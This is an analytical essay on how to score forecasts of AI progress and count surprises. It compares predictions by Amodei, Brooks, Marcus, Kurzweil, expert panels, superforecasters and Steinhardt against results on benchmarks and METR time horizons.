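| Task, wide reading | AI writes 90% of all new code |
| Deadline | September 10, 2025, the later end of his range |
| Confidence | "I think", with no probability |
| Mark | Scorable under stated readings |

The wide reading fits his words better, because he was describing a "world". The phrase "what we are finding" gives the narrow reading some support, since it could refer to his own company, and he is more likely to be right under that reading.

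*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, about its own product, and it may leave out drafts and throwaway scripts because it counts only code that went into a shared codebase. "Over 80%" could mean 91%, but a company that had passed 90% would probably have said so. If so, Anthropic was still below 90% eight months after the deadline in Amodei's forecast, and the forecast failed on the narrow reading unless the share had been higher earlier and then fallen.

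Nobody measures this figure for all the world's code, so we have to infer whether the forecast held on the wide reading. Google has given a figure of 75% for its own new code. The average employer of programmers is unlikely to be ahead of Google, which builds AI models and has every reason to use them. The forecast therefore almost certainly failed on the wide reading too, and by a larger margin.

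This is a downward surprise with Amodei as the observer, but he may have been closer to the truth than many of the people who laughed at him. Someone who expected the share at Anthropic to stay in the low single digits would have been wrong by more than 75 percentage points by May 2026.

Amodei went on to say that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. The word "may" makes that forecast unscorable. A Fortune caption omitted it and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year, which would be scorable and wrong. Earlier in the conversation, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. Applying that figure to the forecast about code would give it a probability that he never stated.

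The share of code that AI writes depends on how much people use AI as well as on what it can do. A cautious company may write by hand what a model could have written, and a careless one may let a model generate code that nobody needs. So a share below 90% doesn't prove that AI was unable to write 90%, and anyone who includes this forecast in a capability count should label it as indirect evidence.

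In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may fairly describe his long-range views, but a two-year allowance would excuse almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months. The coder therefore has to set the tolerance from what the speaker said when making the forecast.

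### Sceptics under the same rules

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He keeps the original wording in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and puts his comments beside it, so readers can check his grades. He concludes that the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

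Many of Brooks's dates have the form "no earlier than". A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the thing arrives before 2028, so it is still right if the thing arrives in 2060 or never. Such dates can record upward surprises but not downward ones. Some of his predictions also have a "by" date, and those can fail in both directions.

In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven predictions before their dates had come. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he counted all six as correct. The seventh was a deadline for space tourism companies to be flying more than once a week by 2026, and he concedes that he was too optimistic. He also calls one of the six, about electric car sales, "probably wildly optimistic", but a "no earlier than" prediction is still correct if the event happens late.

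Only three of the seven concern what AI can do. They are driverless taxis in 50 large American cities, a robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, and a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door. All three are dated 2028, so grading them in 2026 requires a new forecast for the next eighteen months. Brooks gives good reasons for his forecast, including the lack of any plausible demonstration of the parcel robot, but a strict counter would wait until 2028 to grade them.

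His definitions have moved in both directions. He relaxed his original standard for the taxis to include services in which remote staff can intervene, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. But he also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what companies had promised. He may be right about the difference, but the category lets him claim accuracy where another grader might record an upward surprise.

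One of his successes is open to question too. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts large language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are themselves deep learning, so a literal grader would leave the item open until the end of 2027. Brooks also judges that he was too optimistic in expecting products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term context, but a grader who accepts the memory features of current chatbots as long-term context might score that prediction more generously.

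Marcus also publishes predictions, usually for the year ahead. At the start of 2025, he judged in *Review of past predictions* that his seven main predictions for 2024 were all "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. Four of the seven concern prices, competitive advantage, corporate adoption and profits, so they belong in a separate count from predictions about capabilities. The other three were that there would be seven to ten models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, no massive advance, and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

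The prediction about hallucinations was right. The predicted range for the number of models was too low, but that prediction was still right if its point was that many companies would catch up. Marcus defined "no massive advance" as "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5", and he was right by that test because OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year. He may still have been wrong in the general sense of the phrase, because 2024 also brought o1 and the announcement of o3, models that work through a problem at length before answering, which some people regard as the largest advance in years. Depending on the reading, he got between one and three of the three predictions right.

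Marcus then listed 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by high, medium and low confidence, which is more than most commentators do. Some are easy to score, such as his high-confidence prediction that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks connected with his bet against the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Others are almost certain to come true. His prediction that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI" holds if models still make things up, even if they do so a tenth as often. If he had predicted a specific error rate on a specific test, readers could check whether he had underestimated the improvement.

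Marcus's prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025 contradicts Elon Musk's guess, made in April 2024, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The two claims have almost the same deadline, so someone counting surprises can apply one definition to both and grade a sceptic and an optimist on the same event. By any demanding definition, Marcus was right and Musk was wrong.

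Marcus admits he was "flat out wrong" about investors, and says his prediction of a year of disillusionment was overstated and deserves partial credit. But he wrote, interpreted and graded the predictions himself. A writer at Planned Obsolescence instead registered forecasts for 2025 in a survey run by Sage, which set the questions and later posted the answers. On the five benchmark questions, AI systems scored somewhat lower than the writer had expected, a modest downward surprise.

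### How much the grader matters

Ray Kurzweil published a list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By his own count, he got either 102 out of 108 right or 127 out of 147. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* describes how Stuart Armstrong sought an outside opinion by splitting the predictions into 172 statements and asking for volunteers online to grade them. Eighteen people volunteered and nine graded the statements, each in a different random order. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second set of volunteers did a separate assessment through a site called Youtopia, and Armstrong (2013) reports both results in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

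| Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 94% | At most 6% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% | At most 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil has an obvious interest in the result, but that may not be the whole explanation. The two groups of volunteers had no such stake, and they still differed by 12 points on how much was true. Readers who discussed the results suggested other causes: many predictions were vague, some volunteers may not have known how far certain technologies had spread by 2009, and Kurzweil may have thought them more widespread than they were.

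A forecaster's score also depends on how predictions are split into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. The sentence therefore scored 50%, even though its only daring claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a score, because if several statements depend on one technology and it doesn't arrive, the same mistake is counted several times.

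Armstrong points out that even 30% is much better than chance, since these weren't yes-or-no questions, and he calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. It is hard to say how much better, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored in 1999. Whoever counts the predictions can at least limit the grader's influence by fixing the list of statements in advance, giving it to several people who have no stake in the result, and publishing the range of their grades next to the average.

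## Whose expectations to use

Public predictions come only from people who chose to make them. Surveys and tournaments also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet, but their organizers choose whom to invite, and many of those invited don't respond. The resulting groups know different things, so a result that surprises one group may be roughly what another expected.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. About 20% replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts.

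Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias overall, but the survey probably under-represents people at the companies that build the largest models, who are the most likely to know what the next system will do.

If a result surprises this group, general knowledge of the field wasn't enough to foresee it. Someone in the field may still have foreseen it, since many conference authors work on problems far from the one in the question.

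A group's view of one capability is also a poor guide to its view of another. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2059 as the date by which an AI would have an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller, while those surveyed in 2019 gave 2034. Yet the date for machines that can do nearly all human work barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, that date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a shift of that size could be due to chance in so small a group.

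### One group, two answers

The two wordings that gave such different dates for the school essay, one asking for a year and the other for a probability, also divide researchers on much larger questions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023:

| Milestone | Asked for a year: time until a 50% chance | Asked for a probability |
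|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

On the "every task" question, researchers' forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2043 under one wording and in 2063 under the other. If machines reach that level in 2053, they will be ten years late or ten years early, depending on which half of the sample serves as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate 2019 survey, where people who had to name a year gave timelines 57% shorter than people who had to name a probability.

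The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. But when the survey team pooled the two wordings, researchers' even-chance date was 2047 for tasks and, in Adamczewski's table, 2110 for occupations. Respondents may think of an occupation as more than its tasks, or they may never have compared the two. Adamczewski also finds that people quote the date for tasks far more often, which makes researchers as a group sound more confident of rapid progress than their full answers suggest.

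There is no obvious way to decide which answer is the real expectation. Adamczewski averages the answers about tasks and occupations, and recommends quoting two points instead of a single median: a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also shows that a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%, so full automation by then would surprise some of them and match what others expected. Someone counting surprises can at least grade each wording separately and report whether the direction of the surprise changes.

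### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute later counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

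Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Four AI results stood out, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to them:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
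|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, participants forecast the best score any system would reach by June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the percentages the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", but its summary doesn't list the cut-off scores. The percentages presumably refer to the actual score or higher, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, and the percentages presumably refer to gold by 2025.

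If so, the means should be compared with 50%, because a good forecaster would, on average, give results "this high or higher" a 50% chance. With four unrelated questions, a good forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less only about once in a thousand. But the same advances in language models raised all four results, so this may be closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups clearly underestimated the results, and the superforecasters missed by more.

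The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were different people in each field, but both groups expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. This is a reason to doubt that the AI experts understood their subject better. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of their own subject, and AI happened to advance quickly.

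There were also few AI specialists. On a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, the domain experts' forecast of 9% came from five people, while the superforecasters' 1% came from about thirty. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the 24.6% considerably.

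Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between the middle of a class and its bottom 3%.

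Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. That explanation doesn't apply to the AI benchmarks, because a no-change rule would have left the scores at their 2022 level and so must have missed by more than a forecaster who expected any improvement.

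The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median also did somewhat better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. A count based on individual forecasts would record more and larger surprises, so "the superforecasters" should mean their median forecast.

Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. So the AI results are evidence of how well people forecast AI two or three years ahead, but they don't establish which group is right about the long run.

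### The monthly expert panel

The tournament's forecasts date from 2022. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts for new forecasts roughly every month. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so "the median expert" is often not an AI researcher. The mix seems to matter little. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

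In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

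The direction is right, but the set had only 15 problems. The forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note under the post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI systems could already solve collectively.

The panel's forecasts for 2026 also include one about time horizons. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes four times out of five. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and panelists forecast the longest by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their medians:

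| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median and covered more than 80% of the rise that the median expert had expected by December. A record cannot fall, so unless METR revises the figure, this is already an upward surprise for the public. The horizon was still 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters' median. The survey stayed open until May 11, so some panelists may have answered after seeing the result. A careful count would leave out answers from the last few days.

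The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts said 2030. They may expect progress to slow down, or the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Either way, if the horizon reaches eight hours in mid-2028, that will be earlier than the date they gave but later than their implied pace would predict.

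Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in 2022, but that is not a safe basis for assuming that they always expect less of AI. They expected faster progress than experts did on the eight-hour question, and also in forecasting itself. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives panel medians for when AI would beat a superforecaster score from 2024: superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033. By mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, saying that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, which it admits is a small sample.

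### What the panel's percentages mean

The panel's most disputed question described three versions of the year 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid version. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for what had happened. An expert who expects 30% of panelists to choose "rapid" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that forecast. The 23% is therefore an average predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

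After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid version. One of the report's authors defended treating the figures as probabilities, arguing that a group's predictions about its own later judgement can stand in for the probability of an event. That may be a reasonable approximation, but anyone recording a forecast should write down the question people answered.

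Another complaint was that the slow version was already fast. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no slower option to choose. The author replied that they only had to pick the best match, and that some people thought the slow version had already come true. A panelist who expected less could therefore still choose "slow", so that answer can't be recorded as a forecast of dishwasher-loading robots.

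The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also easy to misquote. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. Anyone who records 2050 as the experts' median will therefore understate the surprise if AGI arrives early and overstate it if AGI arrives late.

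### Mistakes about the present

A forecast of when AI will reach some level depends on how capable the forecaster thinks AI is now and how fast they think it is improving. Suppose the best system scores 50 on a test and gains 10 points a year. A forecaster who is right about the pace but thinks the current score is 30 will expect a score of 60 in three years, but the system will reach it in one.

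Something like this seems to have happened in biosecurity. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had said that AI would not match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

Any expert who answered after AI had reached the level in question didn't know what existing systems could do. An expert who answered shortly before then was predicting the future, but still thought AI was about five years from a level it was only months from reaching. Unexpectedly fast progress can't easily explain such a large error over a few months. Biosecurity experts know how hard the laboratory work is, but they don't necessarily follow each new model or see its test results.

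The mistake matters because the participants thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Someone who believed the threshold was five years away would have treated the added risk as a problem for later.

If forecasters misjudge the pace of progress, it makes sense to move their later forecasts earlier. If they misjudge what current systems can do, it is better to show them current results and ask again, because shifting the dates of forecasters who already know those results would overcorrect. A survey can separate the two errors by asking people what they think the best system can do today.

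### Platform crowds and the public

Forecasters on a platform choose which questions to answer, so "the Metaculus forecast" may come from hundreds of people or from very few. One version of the forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* came from 15 people. Their median was November 2025, and the middle half of their probability ran from late June 2025 to late August 2026. The gold-level result came in July 2025, near the early end of that range.

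This doesn't show that the platform's users were better forecasters than the tournament's superforecasters, who gave gold 2.3%. The platform's question required a publicly available language model, so the July result doesn't by itself resolve it. The superforecasters also had to stop updating in October 2022, while platform users can revise their forecasts as new results appear. Anyone counting surprises therefore has to use a platform's forecast from a date chosen in advance. Otherwise they can make almost any surprise disappear by using a forecast from just before the result.

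Users of forecasting platforms can read expert surveys, company announcements and each other's comments. A surprise to a large crowd therefore suggests that the public evidence was misleading or that people misread it. For example, the crowd's median forecast for the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a benchmark for finding objects in pictures, was about 58.9, but the actual score was 63.3. One person who reviewed the forecasts saw no sudden jump in the results that could explain the miss.

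The panel also records what the general public expects in advance, where previously there were mostly reactions after the event. Most of its 1,400 public members had taken an active part in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to resemble the US population, but they are probably still more attentive than average. In the panel's early surveys, they expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%.

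Public surprise is weak evidence that progress was hard to foresee, because most people had no reason to look into it. It is better evidence of how prepared people were. A school that wants to know whether parents and teachers expected machine-written essays should ask them, even if researchers predicted the date correctly.

### Developers

Developers know about unreleased models, failed training runs and the computing power they plan to use next. Outsiders can't see most of what developers expect, and each company chooses what to publish.

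OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, is a rare exception. OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way and tracked how their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell as computing power grew. It then extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. The prediction was close, though the small models had used as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

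OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This was a small downward surprise for OpenAI, although many outsiders found the model astonishing.

These predictions have limits as a record of expectations. OpenAI says it registered the programming forecasts before training ended, but it published them afterwards, along with the results. The forecasts also assumed a particular training run, so their accuracy doesn't show that anyone knew years earlier when such a run would take place. OpenAI also acknowledges in the report that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a reasoning task called hindsight neglect, earlier models had done worse as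 they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Later public forecasts from laboratories have been broader. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected AI systems by 2027 to match the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast is more useful than a chief executive's remark because the company put it in writing and gave a date, but it doesn't name a test that would show whether it came true. A company that is raising money or trying to influence policy also has reasons to publish its bolder expectations and keep its doubts private.

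If a system surprises its own developer, even people with private information misjudged what the method would produce. Outsiders may be surprised only because the developer kept quiet about what it knew.

### Matching the observer to the question

The observer should be the person or group whose forecasts the reader wants to rely on, correct or judge, so the choice depends on the purpose of the count.

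| What the reader wants to know | Observer to use |
|---|---|
| Whether to move a published expert forecast earlier or later | Earlier medians from the same kind of experts, with the same wording |
| Whether well-informed outsiders could have foreseen a result | Medians of superforecasters, experts and large platform crowds on the same date |
| Whether a training method produced something unexpected | The developer, from predictions made before training |
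| Whether an institution or the public was unprepared | The people concerned, asked before the release |
| Whether to trust a particular commentator | That commentator's own dated claims |

If several groups of observers are suitable, a count of surprises should report results for each group separately. An average of superforecasters' and the public's forecasts describes neither group's expectation, and its errors would change with the size of each sample.

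Suppose a government office wants to know in late 2026 whether to move the expert panel's AI forecasts earlier. The domain experts' 24.6% is closer to what the office needs than the superforecasters' more striking 9.7% from 2022, but it may come from only a handful of specialists, whereas the panel is larger and includes economists and policy staff. The panel's own errors would be the best guide, but it has existed only since 2025. On the two near-term questions here, the experts greatly underestimated progress in programming, and their time-horizon forecast could still prove too high or too low. The office has some reason to move short-range benchmark forecasts earlier, but much less reason to apply the same shift to the panel's date for general AI, which depends on a different question and on a vote that may not take place for decades.

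## What to compare the outcome with

After choosing an observer, anyone counting surprises has to choose a baseline. The four usual baselines are no change, a continued trend, a forecaster's median and a forecaster's full probability distribution. Each is used to answer a different question, and a single result can be far above one and well below another.

The four baselines can be far apart, as scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, show. All four appear in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), a July 2022 post that forecast the best score any AI system would have by June 30, 2023. The best score was 50.3% at the time of the post and 69.6% a year later.

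| Baseline | Value for June 2023 | Where 69.6% falls |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19.3 points above |
| The trend since March 2021 continues | 85.1% | 15.5 points below |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 3.4 points below |
| Steinhardt's distribution | 10% chance of less than 55%, 10% chance of more than 90% | Near the middle |

The difference between the outcome and a no-change baseline measures how much progress there was. It counts against a forecaster only if the forecaster expected the score to stay the same, and Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

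A result that misses the trend means that progress sped up or slowed down, which need not surprise anyone. Steinhardt calculated the trend value of 85.1% but didn't believe it, because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped at first and then levelled off. He guessed that progress would continue at about 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%. The extrapolation itself is also inexact. He used a gain of 2.9 points a month, but the two scores he started from are almost sixteen months apart, which makes the gain about 2.7 points a month and the trend value about 83%.

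The median shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, and the distribution shows whether the forecaster had considered such a result unlikely. Steinhardt had put 41% of his probability below 69.6%, so by his own forecast this was an ordinary outcome.

Only the median forecast and the forecast distribution record what somebody expected, so a count of surprises should use them where they exist. If nobody wrote down a forecast, the count can use a trend instead, but it then measures changes in the pace of progress and should be labeled that way.

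### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts uses years to measure how far progress outpaces a trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the new progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the number of years it did take. In its example, a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of 100 years or more large.

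AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to 38 trends, including two from AI. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and none for AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose win in a 2012 competition drew many researchers to deep learning.

AlexNet may still have been surprising, because ten years of progress is a very high bar in a field that moves quickly. On MATH, ten years of progress at 2.9 points a month would be 348 points, but the scale ends at 100, so no score could qualify. Months are a better unit for AI benchmarks. AI systems gained 19.3 points on MATH in the twelve months to June 2023. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 6.7 months, so the result was about five months behind the trend.

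The measure also depends on the curve one fits to the old data. AI Impacts' researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly had another shape, and chose the starting year by judgement. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship far larger than the warships of its day, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

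Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on when it comes. After one jump, the researchers usually kept the old trend, but after two in a row they started a new, faster one, so a third equally large advance could count as normal. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years and judged only 20 of them to be clear departures from an established trend. In the other cases, the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to predict the next value with confidence.

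### One model, three trends

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic on February 24, 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24. Over those 273 days, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. METR has published trends with both longer and shorter doubling times than this, so whether Opus 4.5 is ahead of the trend or behind it depends on which trend is used.

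The value a trend implies is 60 minutes × 2^(273/d), where 273 is the number of days elapsed and d is the doubling time in days. The last column uses AI Impacts' method.

| METR's doubling time | Published | Implied horizon | Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months (models since 2019) | March 2025 | About 150 minutes | About 8 months ahead |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | January 2026 | About 254 minutes | About 6 weeks ahead |
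| 88.6 days (models since 2024) | January 2026 | About 508 minutes | About 2 months behind |

Of the three, only the seven-month figure was available before Opus 4.5 came out. METR calculated the other two afterwards, from data that included Opus 4.5, so using them means judging the model partly against itself. They can describe how fast AI was improving, but nobody could have based a forecast on them in the spring of 2025.

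According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, however, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. That range implies a time horizon of about 210 to 480 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the result falls inside it. The result was therefore a large upward surprise for readers who relied on METR's main trend, but not for those who took the note seriously.

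The measurements are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That range includes both 254 and 508, so the data can't show whether the model was ahead of or behind either of the faster trends. The seven-month value of 150 lies just below the interval, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes also has a wide interval, from 32 to 106. Starting from 106 minutes, the seven-month trend would give about 260. Combining the two extremes probably overstates the doubt, since both models attempted the same tasks and an unrepresentative set of tasks would tend to shift both figures in the same direction. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, argues that METR's data show the trend over several years but are too noisy for shorter periods, which would include the nine months between these two models.

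METR had also changed its tasks. The January figures come from 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, compared with 14 before. On the old set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 scored 289, so the comparison between them hardly changes. Other models' scores changed much more. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A prediction that GPT-5 would reach a three-hour horizon would have been wrong on the old tasks and right on the new ones. Because the older models' scores fell and the newer ones' rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. A forecast made when the old tasks were in use should be graded on those tasks if the scores exist.

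Then, in March 2026, METR corrected an error in its horizon estimates. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that an extra term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models. The correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, Opus 4.5's would be 256 minutes, almost exactly on the 131-day trend (which the correction would also shift a little).

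Other defensible ways of fitting the curve would lower recent horizons by up to another 35%. Applying both reductions in full would leave Opus 4.5 at about 166 minutes, still slightly above the seven-month trend. So Opus 4.5 was probably ahead of the trend METR published beforehand, though by how much is unclear. The data are too imprecise to establish whether it was ahead of the trend since 2023 or behind the trend since 2024.

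### Steinhardt's forecasts, a year apart

Steinhardt's 2021 contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. On MMLU, the best score was 67.5%, which was 10.4 points above the forecast of 57.1%. On MATH, forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it reached 50.3%, well outside the range they had thought likely. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only by June 2025, about three years later.

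Google announced Minerva, the model behind the MATH result, on the day of the deadline. Until then, the best score had been about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high, and the contest's most famous upward surprise would have counted as a small downward one.

A few weeks later Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour of discussion with his research group. They listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated how much each might add. They also looked at how often new language models appeared and how scores on other benchmarks had risen. This gave him a median of 71% for MATH, which he raised to 73% after seeing that Metaculus users expected 74%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts with the results.

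| Benchmark | Score in mid-2022 | Hypermind's median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
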